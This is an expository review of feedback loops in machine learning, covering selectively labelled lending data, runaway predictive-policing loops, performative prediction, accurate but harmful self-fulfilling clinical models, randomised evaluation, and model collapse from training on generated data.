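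Several decision-makers who decide differently can reveal more than one can. Suppose two loan officers receive applicants roughly at random, and one approves 60% of them while the other approves the same kinds of people plus another 10% of applicants. The second officer's extra loans show how similar people refused by the first would have done. The outcomes of applicants whom every officer refuses remain unknown. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (Chen, Li and Mao, 2023) works out what can be learned from such differences between decision-makers.

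### Five ways for a decision to come back

Missing labels are only one of the ways in which a decision can affect later data. Pagan and colleagues reviewed 24 papers and sorted the feedback loops in them by what the decision changes. All five kinds can occur in lending, often at the same time:

| Feedback loop | What the decision changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Who turns up | People from a group with many refusals stop applying |
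| Individual | The person | A loan pays for a van, and the borrower's business grows |
| Feature | The recorded information about the person | Repaying a loan raises the borrower's credit score |
| ML model | Which cases enter the training data | Only approved applicants get a repayment record |
| Outcome | The outcome itself | A high interest rate makes default more likely |

Some feedback loops form when people deliberately react to the system, and Pagan and colleagues call these loops adversarial. A loan applicant may open several credit lines because the model rewards it, without becoming any better at repaying. A student may also react to a college's published admission rule by learning more, but then the quality the rule is meant to measure improves along with the student's record.

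They then simulated each loop for a platform that recommends a video to two groups of users. In the sampling loop, users who didn't get the recommendation left, and newcomers tended to come from whichever group was larger. The less interested group fell from 504 of the 1,000 users to 89. In the outcome loop, getting the recommendation made users more likely to click, and not getting it made them less likely to. The retrained model learned to predict these clicks. On a scale from 0 to 1, its estimates of users' actual interest ended up about 0.2 too high for one group and 0.2 too low for the other.

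Two of the simulated loops reduced bias. In one, the platform's records at first understated the second group's interest by 0.2. Each round added accurate new information about what users liked, and the understatement eventually vanished. In the other, the platform started with a useless model and saw clicks only from users it had recommended the video to. Its predictions soon became good for the first group but stayed bad for the second for a long time. The second group's error eventually approached zero too, because noise in the records occasionally led the platform to recommend the video to people it would otherwise have skipped, much as a random experiment would have done.

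### One police officer and two districts

A system that receives new observations every day can still go badly wrong if it misinterprets them. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2018) showed this by modeling software that uses crime records to decide where police should patrol.

An urn contains red balls for recorded incidents in district A and black balls for those in district B. Each morning a police officer draws a ball, puts it back, and patrols the district it represents. If the officer discovers a crime there, another ball of the same colour goes into the urn. The goal is for each district's share of patrols to match its share of crime.

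First suppose that crime is equally common in both districts, so that each should get half the patrols. The share of red balls does settle down in the long run, but at a random value drawn from the distribution

Beta(n_A, n_B)

where n_A and n_B are the numbers of red and black balls at the start. With one ball of each colour, every long-run share between 0% and 100% is equally likely. With 609 red balls and 379 black ones, the share will almost certainly stay close to 62%. No amount of patrolling corrects the starting records, because the district with more records gets more patrols, and these produce more records in the same proportion.

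Now suppose that a patrol discovers a crime 10% of the time in A and 11% of the time in B. The probability that the next new ball is black is

0.11 · n_B / (0.10 · n_A + 0.11 · n_B)

If the urn starts with equal numbers of each color, this probability is 52.4%, which is B's fair share. But once 52.4% of the balls are black, B gets 52.4% of the patrols, and the probability rises to 54.8%. The difference in crime counts twice because it affects both where the officer goes and what the officer finds there. Ensign and colleagues prove that B's share of the patrols tends to 100%.

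When the rates are this close, the system can take a long time to approach the limit. Whenever A's pile grows by a factor of k, B's grows by a factor of about k^1.1. Starting from equal piles, B's share reaches two thirds only after A's pile has grown about a thousandfold. A system that discards old records can move much faster, because each new discovery then makes up a larger share of the records that remain.

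### The Oakland simulation

Ensign and colleagues also ran the urn with figures for Oakland, California, which came from an earlier study of PredPol, a commercial policing program. That study had estimated drug use in each part of the city from public health surveys, so the researchers had a measure of crime that didn't depend on where police had been. The district with the most recorded incidents started with 609 balls and had an estimated 3.69 drug incidents a day. The runner-up started with 379 balls and had 2.82 incidents a day. The first district's fair share of patrols was therefore

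3.69 / (3.69 + 2.82) = 56.7%

To imitate a program that trains on recent data, the simulation removed each ball with a probability of 1% per round. When only the officers' own discoveries counted, the first district's share went to 100%. It also went to 100% against a randomly chosen district that had only 7 past incidents but 2.36 a day, although the first district's fair share in that comparison was 61.0%.

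Residents also report crimes, and in the model they do so wherever the police happen to be. These reports are an outside signal. Let A be the district with less crime, λ* its share of all the residents' reports, and

κ = (weight of reports · total reports) / (weight of discoveries · gap in discoveries between B and A)

Without the removal of old balls, A's long-run share of patrols is

x* = (1 + κ)/2 − √[ ((1 + κ)/2)² − λ*κ ]

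With equal weights for reports and discoveries, the Oakland figures give λ* = 0.433 and κ = 7.48, so x* is 40.1%. The district with more crime gets the other 59.9%, about three percentage points more than its fair share. Ensign and colleagues stress that reports reduce the distortion without removing it, but the reduction is large, from an excess of 43 percentage points to 3.

That depends on residents in both districts being equally willing to call the police, because a signal from outside the loop can have its own bias. If residents in the lower-crime district reported only half as many incidents, the same formula would send 75.5% of patrols to the higher-crime district.

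### Throwing records away to recover the truth

The researchers correct the data on discovered incidents by discarding records from each district in proportion to how often police patrol it. Suppose two districts have the same crime rate, but one gets 90% of the patrols and the other 10%. For every 100 incidents officers discover, about 90 come from the first district and 10 from the second. Discarding 90% of the first district's records and 10% of the second's leaves about nine from each.

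In the urn, the officer draws a second ball after discovering a crime and adds a new one only if the two draws differ in colour. The probabilities of adding a red or a black ball are then

red: (n_A/N) · λ_A · (n_B/N)  black: (n_B/N) · λ_B · (n_A/N)

where N is the total number of balls and λ_A and λ_B are the crime rates. The patrol shares appear in both expressions and cancel, so new balls arrive in the ratio λ_A to λ_B. Reports from residents need no such discarding, because patrols did not produce them.

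With the repair, the urn settled near the right shares. Ensign and colleagues also applied the repair to the records they fed into PredPol's prediction model, without changing the model. Before the repair, the model's predictions varied wildly between runs and did not converge to the right shares, and adding residents' reports did not seem to fix this. With the repair, the predictions were still noisy but moved around the right values.

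The repair assumes that a patrol discovers crime in proportion to how much there is. If officers in one district record offences that officers in the other ignore, the corrected figures will reproduce that difference. The repair also needs some patrols in every district, because it can only reweight records that exist. All of this evidence comes from simulations, so it shows what such a loop can do but doesn't establish what happened in Oakland.

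### When people respond to the prediction

Patrols in the urn model change what police record but not how much crime there is. Often the world responds too. A bank that predicts a high risk of default may charge more interest, which makes the default more likely. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, gave this problem a general mathematical form. They write D(θ) for the distribution of inputs and outcomes that arises when a model with weights θ is in use. The performative risk of the model is its expected loss on the distribution that it brings about:

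PR(θ) = average of ℓ over cases from D(θ)

A model is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk. It is performatively stable if it does at least as well as any other model on the data it produces, so retraining on those data returns the same model.

The two can differ, as one of their examples shows. A coin leans towards heads or towards tails, and the forecast itself pushes it a little further. For the coin that leans towards heads,

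chance of heads = 1/2 + μ + εθ  forecast = 1/2 + θ

and the other coin is the mirror image. Here μ is the coin's own bias and ε is the strength of the forecast's influence. With μ = 0.2 and ε = 0.2, their formulas give:

| Model | Forecast of heads | Actual rate of heads | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained before anyone published a forecast | 70% | 74% | 0.194 |
| Performatively stable | 75% | 75% | 0.188 |
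| Performatively optimal | 83% | 77% | 0.183 |

Retraining moves the forecast from 70% to 74%, then to 74.8%, and so on towards 75%. This stable forecast exactly matches the coin's probability after the forecast has influenced it. The optimal forecast overstates the coin's bias, but has a lower average error because it makes the coin more predictable.

### When does retraining settle down?

Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining converges to a single stable model under a condition with three quantities. The sensitivity ε limits how far the distribution can move when the weights change by one unit. (They measure this by the least effort needed to reshape one distribution into the other, as if moving heaps of earth.) The strong convexity γ is the minimum curvature of the loss, so a large γ means that the best weights are sharply defined. The smoothness β limits how much the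 slope of the loss can change when the data or the weights change. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most

ε · β / γ

so the process converges if ε < γ/β. In a simulation with real credit data, in which applicants adjusted details such as their number of credit lines to get better scores, retraining settled within a few rounds when people responded weakly and diverged when they responded too strongly.

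If any one of the assumptions fails, retraining may never settle. For example, suppose a model publishes a number θ between 0 and 1, and the outcome is 1 if θ is below one half and 0 if it is above. If each retraining sets θ to the latest outcome, θ alternates between 0 and 1 forever. Real decisions with a cut-off can cause similar jumps. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) cites schools in Wisconsin that give extra help to students whose predicted chance of graduating is below a threshold. Students just below the threshold graduate more often than those just above it, so a small change in a prediction can have a large effect on the outcome.

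Farina and Perdomo avoid this problem by choosing at random among the models from successive rounds. They call the mixture stable if no single model would have had a lower average loss on the data the mixture produced. Their theorem covers every learning method whose average loss over many rounds comes arbitrarily close to that of the best fixed model in hindsight, a property called vanishing regret. It requires no assumption about how people respond. In the example that flips for ever, a forecaster who retrains on all past outcomes, instead of just the latest one, comes to publish numbers just above and just below one half. No fixed number would have done better on those outcomes.

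According to a recent proof, finding a single stable model is PPAD-hard in general once εβ/γ exceeds 1, which puts it among problems with no known fast algorithm. Random mixtures of models avoid this difficulty, but a lender might have trouble explaining to an applicant that the model was chosen by chance.

### A stable model can be the worst one

Perdomo and colleagues show that stable and optimal models lie close together when the loss is strongly convex and people respond only weakly to the model. This guarantee weakens as responses grow stronger. In *When Predictions Shape Reality*, a review of 84 works, Fybish and Susnjak (2025) warn that retraining can converge to a stable point with the highest possible performative risk.

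For example, suppose instead that the coin has no bias of its own (μ = 0) but follows forecasts closely (ε = 0.8). A forecast of 100% heads makes heads come up 90% of the time, for an average squared error of 0.10. Retraining then lowers the forecast to 90%, which lowers the rate of heads to 82%. The next retraining lowers the forecast to 82%, and this continues until the forecast reaches 50%, where it matches the rate of heads and stops changing. The average squared error is then 0.25, the highest of any forecast.

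Whether this is a bad result depends on what the forecasts are for. The 50% forecast has the largest error, but it is the only one that doesn't change the coin's odds. Neither stability nor low performative risk measures whether the outcomes are good for anyone. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) proves that social events can always be predicted accurately, however people respond, and also finds that such predictions are often undesirable. For instance, a hospital's forecast of a patient's death can be accurate because doctors acted on it.

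### Does the truth win in the end?

The early theorems cover only weak feedback, and on many platforms the feedback is strong. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, offers a more optimistic account. Suppose that the average outcome for an input x is

s(x) + b · f(x)

where f(x) is the current prediction, b is the strength of its influence, and s(x) is a part that doesn't depend on the model, such as the quality of a video. If the developer retrains with squared error plus a penalty of δ · f(x)², the next model is

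f_new(x) = [ s(x) + b · f(x) ] / (1 + δ)

This converges whenever |b| < 1 + δ, so a large enough penalty ensures convergence however strong the feedback is. The limit is s(x) / (1 + δ − b), a rescaled version of the stable part. In Hardt's example, a click depends 90% on how prominently the platform displays an item and 10% on the item's quality, yet retraining still eventually converges to quality. With b = 0.9 and no penalty, each round removes a tenth of the remaining error, so removing 90% of the initial error takes 22 rounds.

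This result differs from the urn's, where a small difference in crime grew until one district had all the patrols, because the two models learn different quantities. The urn counts incidents, and the count rises with the number of patrols. Hardt's model learns the average outcome per case, so showing a video to more people doesn't by itself raise the estimate. Ensign and colleagues' repair works because it turns counts back into rates.

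Hardt concludes that the ranking of alternatives stays the same, although the absolute numbers change. That holds if the feedback is equally strong for every alternative. If its strength b varies, the limit without a penalty is s(x) / (1 − b(x)), and the order can change. A video with s = 0.20 and b = 0.5 ends up at 0.40, while a worse one with s = 0.15 and b = 0.8 ends up at 0.75.

The result is also about the long run, and a slow loop can hide a large error while the world is moving. Fybish and Susnjak describe work by Khritankov on loops of this kind, which arise when the people who supply the training data also rely on the predictions. The effects may show only after the system has been in use for some time. Hardt's equation makes it possible to put numbers on this. Suppose that sellers of houses follow a website's valuation so closely that

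sale price = 0.9 · valuation + 0.1 · what the house would otherwise fetch

and that the website sets each month's valuations from last month's sale prices. If the underlying market falls by €2,000 a month, valuations settle at €20,000 above it. But sale prices differ from the valuations by only €2,000, so the website measures a tenth of its true error. It has a correct label for every sale, with no delay. The labels don't reveal the problem because they are not an outside signal: the valuations largely determined them.

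A website's developer could correct for the feedback if they knew its strength. In Hardt's model, two rounds of retraining are enough to determine that strength, because each change in the predictions is b/(1 + δ) times the one before. This method fails when the world is also changing, unless the developer knows something about how it is changing.

### Where the lender still has no data

Hardt's convergence results hold even if the model changes how often each kind of case occurs, provided no kind disappears from the data. The lender violates this condition every month, since the applicants it refuses never get a label. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) study retraining under these conditions in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*.

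They begin with an extreme example in which applicants don't respond to the model at all. Nine tenths of them are of type x = −1 and one tenth of type x = 1, and every one of them would repay. The model estimates the chance of repayment as

1 / (1 + exp(−θx))

with θ between 0 and some maximum, and the lender approves those with at least a 50% chance. If it could see everyone's outcome, the best available θ would be 0, which gives every applicant 50%. But once θ is above 0, the lender approves only the second type, sees that they all repay, and pushes θ to its maximum. If that is 5, the model gives the approved type a 99.3% chance of repaying and the refused type 0.7%, although both always repay. The example is contrived, since this model has no way to express that everyone repays. It proves that the gap between training on all applicants and training on approved ones can be as large as the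 range of models allows.

Valdrighi and colleagues propose preparing for the worst outcome that is still plausible. Suppose that the chance of repayment can change by at most L for each unit of difference between two applicants. If L = 0.15 and a refused applicant differs by two units from approved applicants who repay 40% of the time, the refused applicant's chance of repaying lies between 10% and 70%. The lender trains the model on actual outcomes for approved applicants and, for refused ones, on a pessimistic loss calculated from these limits. They prove that this keeps the model within a bounded distance of the stable model that full information would give. The distance is smaller when the limits are narrower.

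A test of the method simulated a credit market with 100,000 applicants per round, where the lender's decisions changed applicants' credit scores. After 400 rounds, the limits for refused applicants were only 8 percentage points apart on average, at about 16% and 24%. The method's results were closer than those of any competing method to the results of a lender that could see every outcome. A method that reused data from earlier rounds did almost exactly as badly as training on the latest approved applicants alone, so more past data of the same kind did not help.

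In these tests the lender knew L in advance. Setting it 50% too high or too low made almost no difference to the performative risk. But the lender can't estimate L from approved applicants alone, because L describes how quickly repayment changes on the way into a region where the lender has made no loans. In another experiment, the researchers estimated L from a small number of applicants the lender had approved at random.

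## Can a system's accuracy improve while its results get worse?

A lender that approves some applicants at random learns outcomes that its refusals would have hidden. But a system can have blind spots even when every outcome is on record. A hospital has a nearly complete record of outcomes, because it usually finds out whether a patient survived, whatever the doctors decided. Yet it can adopt a prediction model that shortens patients' lives and see the model's accuracy go up.

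### Radiotherapy for the wrong patients

van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, describe an imaginary hospital that gives radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer. The treatment has side effects, and experts advise giving it to fewer people. The hospital decides to reserve it for those likely to live longest, since the side effects seem easiest to justify for them. From past records it builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast a tumour grows. Patients with fast-growing tumours tend to die sooner, so the hospital stops treating them. But fast-growing tumours also respond better to radiotherapy, so the patients who lose the treatment are the ones it was helping.

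Suppose that half of the patients have each kind of tumour, and that these are their chances of surviving six months:

| Tumour | With radiotherapy | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Fast-growing | 40% | 20% |
| Slow-growing | 60% | 60% |

When everyone received radiotherapy, 50 of every 100 patients survived, compared with 40 under the new rule. If a model gives only two different scores and ties count as half, AUROC is the average of the share of survivors who had slow-growing tumours and the share of non-survivors who had fast-growing tumours.

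before: (30/50 + 30/50) / 2 = 0.60

after: (30/40 + 40/60) / 2 ≈ 0.71

Ten more patients in every hundred die, but the model looks clearly better because all ten belong to the group with the poor prognosis. If the hospital had instead withheld radiotherapy from the patients with slow-growing tumours, it would have spared as many people the side effects. Survival would have stayed at 50% and AUROC at 0.60, so a committee that compared the two policies by AUROC would choose the one under which more patients die.

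### When does a rise in AUROC mean harm?

To make this general, van Amsterdam and colleagues write π₀ for the old treatment policy and π_f for the policy based on the model f. The new policy treats a patient with feature x only if the prediction exceeds a threshold λ:

π_f(x) = 1 if f(x) > λ, otherwise 0

They call the model self-fulfilling if its AUROC is at least as high under π_f as under π₀, and harmful if some group of patients has a worse expected outcome under π_f than under π₀.

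The paper's main theorem is that a "non-trivial subset" of models is both self-fulfilling and harmful. It assumes that patients differ in a single yes-or-no feature, that the hospital used to treat either everyone or no one and now treats only one of the two groups, and that the mix of patients stays the same. In this setting, every model that predicts survival and is used this way is self-fulfilling if the treatment never lowers anyone's chances, whatever the model's initial AUROC. Such a model is also harmful if everyone used to get the treatment and the group that loses it was benefiting. A good result on historical records, or on records from another hospital, therefore doesn't rule out harm.

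The reasoning depends on the fact that only one group's treatment changes. If the hospital used to treat everyone, the group with the lower prediction loses the treatment. If it used to treat no one, the group with the higher prediction gains it. AUROC rises when the outcomes of the two groups move apart, so the old policy and the meaning of the outcome determine what a rise implies:

| The model predicts | Old policy | New policy | AUROC rises | AUROC falls |
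|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survival | Treat everyone | Treat those likely to survive | Harm | Benefit |
| Survival | Treat no one | Treat those likely to survive | Benefit | Harm |
| Heart attack | Treat everyone | Treat those at high risk | Benefit | Harm |
| Heart attack | Treat no one | Treat those at high risk | Harm | Benefit |

The last row includes the reverse of the radiotherapy case, a good model that seems to get worse. Suppose that two equal groups have a 40% and a 10% risk of a heart attack, and that doctors begin giving the high-risk group a drug that halves its risk. Heart attacks fall from 25 to 15 per hundred patients, and the model's AUROC falls from 0.70 to 0.60. If the drug instead cut the high-risk group's risk to 10%, AUROC would be 0.50, which is no better than guessing. A hospital that judged the model by AUROC would then withdraw it, although its use had prevented 15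 heart attacks per hundred patients.

Few real hospitals fit the assumptions exactly. Doctors usually treated some patients and not others before the model arrived, and most scores take many values. Van Amsterdam and colleagues offer the table for investigating a model that a hospital introduced without a proper test, and advise against using it to check new models routinely. They also ran simulations with a range of treatment effects, keeping the other assumptions. These produced harmful self-fulfilling models without extreme effects, and in some cases AUROC rose by more than 0.1. The simulations can't be used to estimate how many real models have this problem.

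### Calibration reacts, until someone retrains the model

A calibration check would reveal a problem with the radiotherapy model, which predicted 40% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, only 20% of whom now survive. However, van Amsterdam and colleagues prove in a second theorem that a model calibrated on the old records stays calibrated in use only if, for each group, either the treatment policy stays the same or the treatment does not affect the outcome. They conclude that a model that is well calibrated both before and after its introduction is useless for treatment decisions.

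The word "useless" goes slightly too far, because the theorem concerns only the outcome that the model predicts. If the hospital had withheld radiotherapy from patients with slow-growing tumours, the model would have stayed calibrated, and half of the patients would have avoided the side effects without losing anything.

A loss of calibration is some evidence of harm when fewer patients survive than predicted. But it compares this year's patients with those in the old records, so sicker patients or a shortage of nurses could produce the same gap.

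The usual response to poor calibration is to retrain, but here retraining removes the evidence of a problem. The new version predicts 20% survival for fast-growing tumours and 60% for slow-growing ones. The hospital's threshold is 50%, so it keeps treating the same people. Every prediction now matches the outcomes, which makes the model stable in the terms of performative prediction.

*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar hypothetical case. A model predicts 9% survival for patients with severe lung failure who have had a stem-cell transplant. The hospital offers a blood-oxygenating machine only to patients whose predicted survival is at least 10%, so these patients die without it, and the retrained model predicts 0%. If better machines could later save many such patients, the hospital would have no way to notice.

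### Doctors who trust a model that learns from the result

In an earlier paper, *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare*, Adam, Chang and colleagues (2020) simulated such a loop through many rounds of retraining. They used records of 31,269 intensive care stays, about 10% of which ended in death. Their model predicts which patients will die. In the simulation, if the model wrongly predicts death and the doctor believes it, the patient gets painkillers instead of treatment and dies, so the label changes from "survived" to "died". A wrong prediction of survival leaves the label unchanged, because the patient dies despite treatment. The next version of the model learns from the altered labels.

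At first, the model wrongly predicted death for 20% of the patients who would survive. When doctors trusted it completely, this false positive rate rose with each update, as measured on separate patients whose labels the model could not affect. AUROC on the same patients stayed level because it depends only on the order of the scores, which hardly changed while the cut-off moved to include more of the patients who would survive.

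After each update, Adam and colleagues reset the cut-off so that the false positive rate in the accumulated records was 20% again. A hospital that did the same would have seen a steady 20%, because its records counted the extra deaths as correct predictions.

Retraining on only the most recent year of data was one of the worst methods, although earlier research had favoured it as the fastest way to adapt to changes in the hospital. In one comparison, a model not updated since 1997 did better than one retrained every year. The false positive rate rose more slowly when doctors followed the model only part of the time. The most effective fix the researchers tried was to exclude from the new training data every patient the model had predicted would die.

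Adam and colleagues call this a worst-case analysis. The simulation makes every trusted false alarm fatal, which is much harsher than most hospital decisions.

### The outcome under the other decision

In all of these cases, the records lack what would have happened if the doctors had decided differently. Let Y₁ be a patient's outcome with the treatment and Y₀ the outcome without it, and let T be 1 if the patient gets it and 0 otherwise. The hospital records

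Y = T · Y₁ + (1 − T) · Y₀

so it sees either Y₁ or Y₀, never both. The unseen one is called the counterfactual outcome. The treatment's effect on a patient is Y₁ − Y₀, and no row of any database contains that difference. Unlike the lender, the hospital has a label for everyone, but only under the decision it took.

Successful treatment can therefore make a useful warning sign look worthless. In *The early warning paradox*, Logan Ellis, Palmer and colleagues (2025) tested how well single measurements predicted death within 24 hours at King's College Hospital in London. Haemoglobin did no better than chance, although a low level can mean that a patient is bleeding. Age did far better. They attribute this to doctors treating patients with low haemoglobin in time, while nobody can treat age. The data alone can't rule out that haemoglobin is simply a weak predictor of death within a day. But if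 the explanation is right, a model trained on such records learns to find the patients who will die regardless of treatment and overlooks those whom doctors can save.

The missing outcomes matter most when the decision is to stop treatment. Most deaths among patients resuscitated from cardiac arrest follow a decision to limit or withdraw life support, and each death then seems to confirm the poor prognosis. Elmer, Coppler and colleagues (2025), in *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest*, asked 38 experts to review the 1,431 patients at one centre who had died after such a decision, from failing organs or from another arrest. The experts estimated each patient's chance of waking up and leaving hospital alive if life support had continued:

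| Chance of recovery | At least one expert thought so | All reviewers thought so |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1% | 64% of patients | 16% |
| At least 10% | 14% | 1% |

Doctors, rather than a model, made these prognoses. The estimates are also experts' guesses about outcomes that nobody saw, and those experts' experience comes from hospitals where the same thing happens.

A German study, *Neuroprognostication after cardiac arrest in patients without withdrawal of life-sustaining therapy* (Goetze, Rémi and colleagues, 2026), followed 101 people who were still in a coma three days after a cardiac arrest and whose doctors did not withdraw life support in the first four weeks. After a year, 33 had a good outcome. A single unfavourable test result did not rule out a good outcome. In the first week, 5 of 29 patients who later did well had lost the reflexes of the pupil and cornea. But nobody with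 two or more unfavourable results within 14 days did well.

This is evidence that the combined tests mostly detect a poor prognosis rather than cause one. But only 33 patients had good outcomes, so the true error rate could still be about 9% even though the tests made no errors. The study also had to leave out 39 patients after doctors withdrew their life support early. Their test results were at least as bad as those of the patients who did poorly, which makes a large bias less likely but doesn't rule it out.

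### What a randomised trial adds

A randomised trial can show outcomes both with and without the model for groups of patients, though not for a single patient. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend choosing at random which caregivers have access to the model. With enough caregivers, the two groups of patients should be alike in everything else, so any difference in their average outcomes comes from the model.

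Logan Ellis and colleagues describe two randomised trials of pop-up alerts for acute kidney injury. The alerts changed what doctors did, but neither trial showed that patients did better. At the non-teaching hospitals in one trial, 15.6% of patients died in the group with alerts and 8.6% in the group without. This result comes from one subgroup, so it doesn't show that such alerts are harmful in general. But no measure of how accurately the alerts detected kidney injury could have revealed the difference in deaths.

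Other systems seem to save lives. *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows*, a review from January 2026, cites preliminary results from a randomised trial in which mortality was 35.6% lower with CONCERN, an early warning system.

Much of the evidence on models in use is harder to interpret. According to *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a systematic review from August 2026, claims that sepsis models reduce deaths rest on studies without randomisation. One study found 18.7% fewer deaths, in relative terms, among patients whose care teams confirmed the model's alert within three hours. But teams may respond faster on well-staffed shifts or to patients who are more obviously ill, and both factors affect survival regardless of the alert. Another study compared deaths before and after a model's introduction and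 found a 17% reduction after adjusting for patient mix, season and long-term trends. *Clinical Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction Model for Cardiac Arrest* also reports fewer cardiac arrests and deaths with a warning model, again without randomisation.

Trials can also help measure accuracy. *Measuring Model Performance in the Presence of an Intervention* (Chen, Sjoding and Wiens, 2025) considers hospitals that phone discharged patients at high risk of readmission. The calls prevent some readmissions, so the outcomes of patients who are called don't show what would have happened without the call. The remaining patients are a biased sample, and if everyone above a fixed risk threshold gets a call, reweighting fails for the same reason as with the lender's refused applicants.

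If the hospital instead assigns the calls at random, it can compute an unbiased AUROC from the patients who weren't called. Chen, Sjoding and Wiens also use the patients who were. From the uncalled group, they estimate each called patient's risk of readmission without a call, ω(x). One part of their method then counts each called patient as a readmission with weight ω(x) and as a non-readmission with weight 1 − ω(x). In their experiments, this approach identified the better of two models more reliably than ignoring the called patients did.

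Even a perfect AUROC for predicting outcomes without the intervention would not show that using the model helps patients. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Prediction Model Impact Using Observational Data*, point out that a doctor may not see the model's recommendation or may override it, and the patient may never get the treatment the doctor chose. "Model-guided care" can therefore mean several policies with different results, and ordinary records often don't show which one a hospital followed. A stored risk score doesn't prove that a doctor saw it, and a treatment that matches the recommendation may be what the doctor would have chosen anyway.

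### Assumptions in place of a trial

Without randomisation, the missing outcomes have to be estimated another way. *Designing a quasi-experiment to study the clinical impact of adaptive risk prediction* (2025) compares patients just above a model's treatment threshold with patients just below it. The two groups should be nearly alike, as long as nobody adjusts the inputs to get a patient over the threshold. The comparison is most convincing near the threshold, and it gets more complicated when the hospital updates the model, because earlier patients' outcomes then affect how doctors treat later ones.

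Another method estimates a range of possible results instead of a single value. *Bounding the Causal Impact of ML-assisted Decision-Making via Counterfactual Correctness* (2026) starts from records made before a hospital had any model. It assumes that patients without an alert will do as well as before, that a correct alert never makes the outcome worse, and that a wrong one never makes it better. The range was 0.140 wide for a model that raised few alerts and 0.454 wide for one that raised many more, so the method is least informative about the models that would change care most. If the subgroup result from the kidney trial is real, correct alerts can make outcomes worse, contrary to the method's assumption.

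A developer can also include the treatment decision in the model, so that it predicts a patient's outcome under each treatment separately. Balcarcel and colleagues favour this in some settings, but note that with ordinary records it requires strong assumptions about unmeasured differences between treated and untreated patients. If doctors gave a drug mainly to patients who looked stronger, and did not record that judgement, the drug will seem to work better than it does.

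Judging a model only by patients who didn't get the treatment also has limits. *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (2022) describes a simulation in which doctors treated nearly everyone with a predicted risk above 50%. When the model became inaccurate mainly for the highest-risk patients, a monitor took much longer to detect the problem than it did when treatment was unrelated to the prediction, because hardly any high-risk patients went untreated.

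### Cost, ethics and how often this happens

Balcarcel, van Amsterdam and colleagues call randomised trials the gold standard but doubt that they can keep up. A trial is expensive and can take years, and by the time it ends, the developer may have changed the model or the hospital may have changed its treatments. *Data reuse enables cost-efficient randomized trials of medical AI models* (2025) proposes a trial design for updated models that reuses data from an earlier version's trial. The old version would also have flagged many of the patients the new one flags, so researchers mainly need new evidence on the rest. This saves money only if the treatment still works as it did in the first trial.

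The ethical objection to randomizing patients is strongest when doctors have good reason to think that one option is better. For example, it would be unethical to withdraw life support at random to test a prognosis. The objection is much weaker for a new alert of unknown value, because patients without it may do better, as they did at the non-teaching hospitals in the kidney trial. Hospitals that introduce a model everywhere at once are also experimenting on their patients, but without a comparison group.

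Researchers don't yet know how often a model harms patients while its accuracy looks good, but the theorem suggests where this is more likely. Most early warning models are used to direct extra treatment to high-risk patients. If that treatment helps everyone, AUROC falls after the model is introduced, so hospitals are more likely to abandon a good model than to keep a harmful one. The risk that AUROC rises while patients are harmed is greater when a model is used to withhold treatment, or when the treatment hurts some of the people who get it.

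## What happens when a model learns from its own outputs or its own judgement?

A lender's or hospital's decisions affect which outcomes its model learns from, but real borrowers and patients still produce those outcomes. A language model can write its own training data. Developers use such data by accident when they collect web pages that earlier models wrote, and on purpose when human text runs short or when marking millions of answers by hand would cost too much. A model that trains on its own outputs may gradually lose whatever is rare in the data, a failure researchers call model collapse. A model that also marks its own answers, and trains on the marks, may become more certain without being right more often.

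### Why rare cases disappear

A normal distribution is enough to show model collapse. Suppose someone measures 100 values, calculates their mean and variance, and throws the values away. A computer draws 100 new values from the normal distribution with that mean and variance, calculates the mean and variance of the new values, and repeats. With the usual formula, each new variance is right on average:

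average of σ²_new = σ²_old

Yet in nearly every run, the variance eventually shrinks towards zero. The changes multiply, and a rise of 20% followed by a fall of 20% leaves 96% of the original. The average stays level only because the variance grows enormously in a few runs. With samples of 100, the typical variance halves in about 69 generations. A value at least three standard deviations from the mean, which at first came up once in 370 draws, then comes up about once in 45,000, even if the mean has stayed in place. (It usually hasn't, because errors in the mean also add up.)

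Words can vanish in the same way. If a word is one in every 1,000 that a model produces, 61% of 500-word samples won't contain it. A new model that learns only the frequencies in such a sample gives the word a probability of zero, so the word can never come back.

Jangjoo, Marsili and Roudi (2025), in *Lost in Retraining*, prove that for a broad class of simple models, repeatedly fitting a model to its own outputs reduces diversity until no randomness remains in the quantities the model tracks. If the model tracks only frequencies, one item eventually becomes its only output. Each item's chance of being that one equals its starting share, so an item that starts at 2% has a 2% chance. Averaged over many runs, the shares still match the starting ones, even though every run ends with a single item at 100%.

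*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) made the term "model collapse" widely known. In early collapse, a model loses rare cases, which is hard to notice because its overall performance may even seem to improve. In late collapse, it loses most of its variety. In one test, after nine generations of training on earlier models' output, a language model continued a passage about church towers with a list of jackrabbits with different-coloured tails.

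### Keeping real data in the mix

The runs above collapse because they discard the old data at each generation, which developers have little reason to do. *Who's afraid of synthetic data?* summarises results from Kazdan and colleagues (2025), who found that replacing real data with synthetic data reliably caused collapse across a range of tasks. Performance could stay stable when they kept the real data and added synthetic data to it. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) proves that, under standard statistical assumptions, adding data in this way can prevent collapse even as the real share shrinks towards zero. It also constructs artificial cases that break those assumptions, in which models collapse arbitrarily fast.

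More synthetic data can also help in theory, but the amounts needed are discouragingly large. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) analyzes an example where every refit adds a small error in the same direction. The errors stay under control if the sample grows slightly faster than the square of the number of generations, so generation 100 would need more than 10,000 times the original sample.

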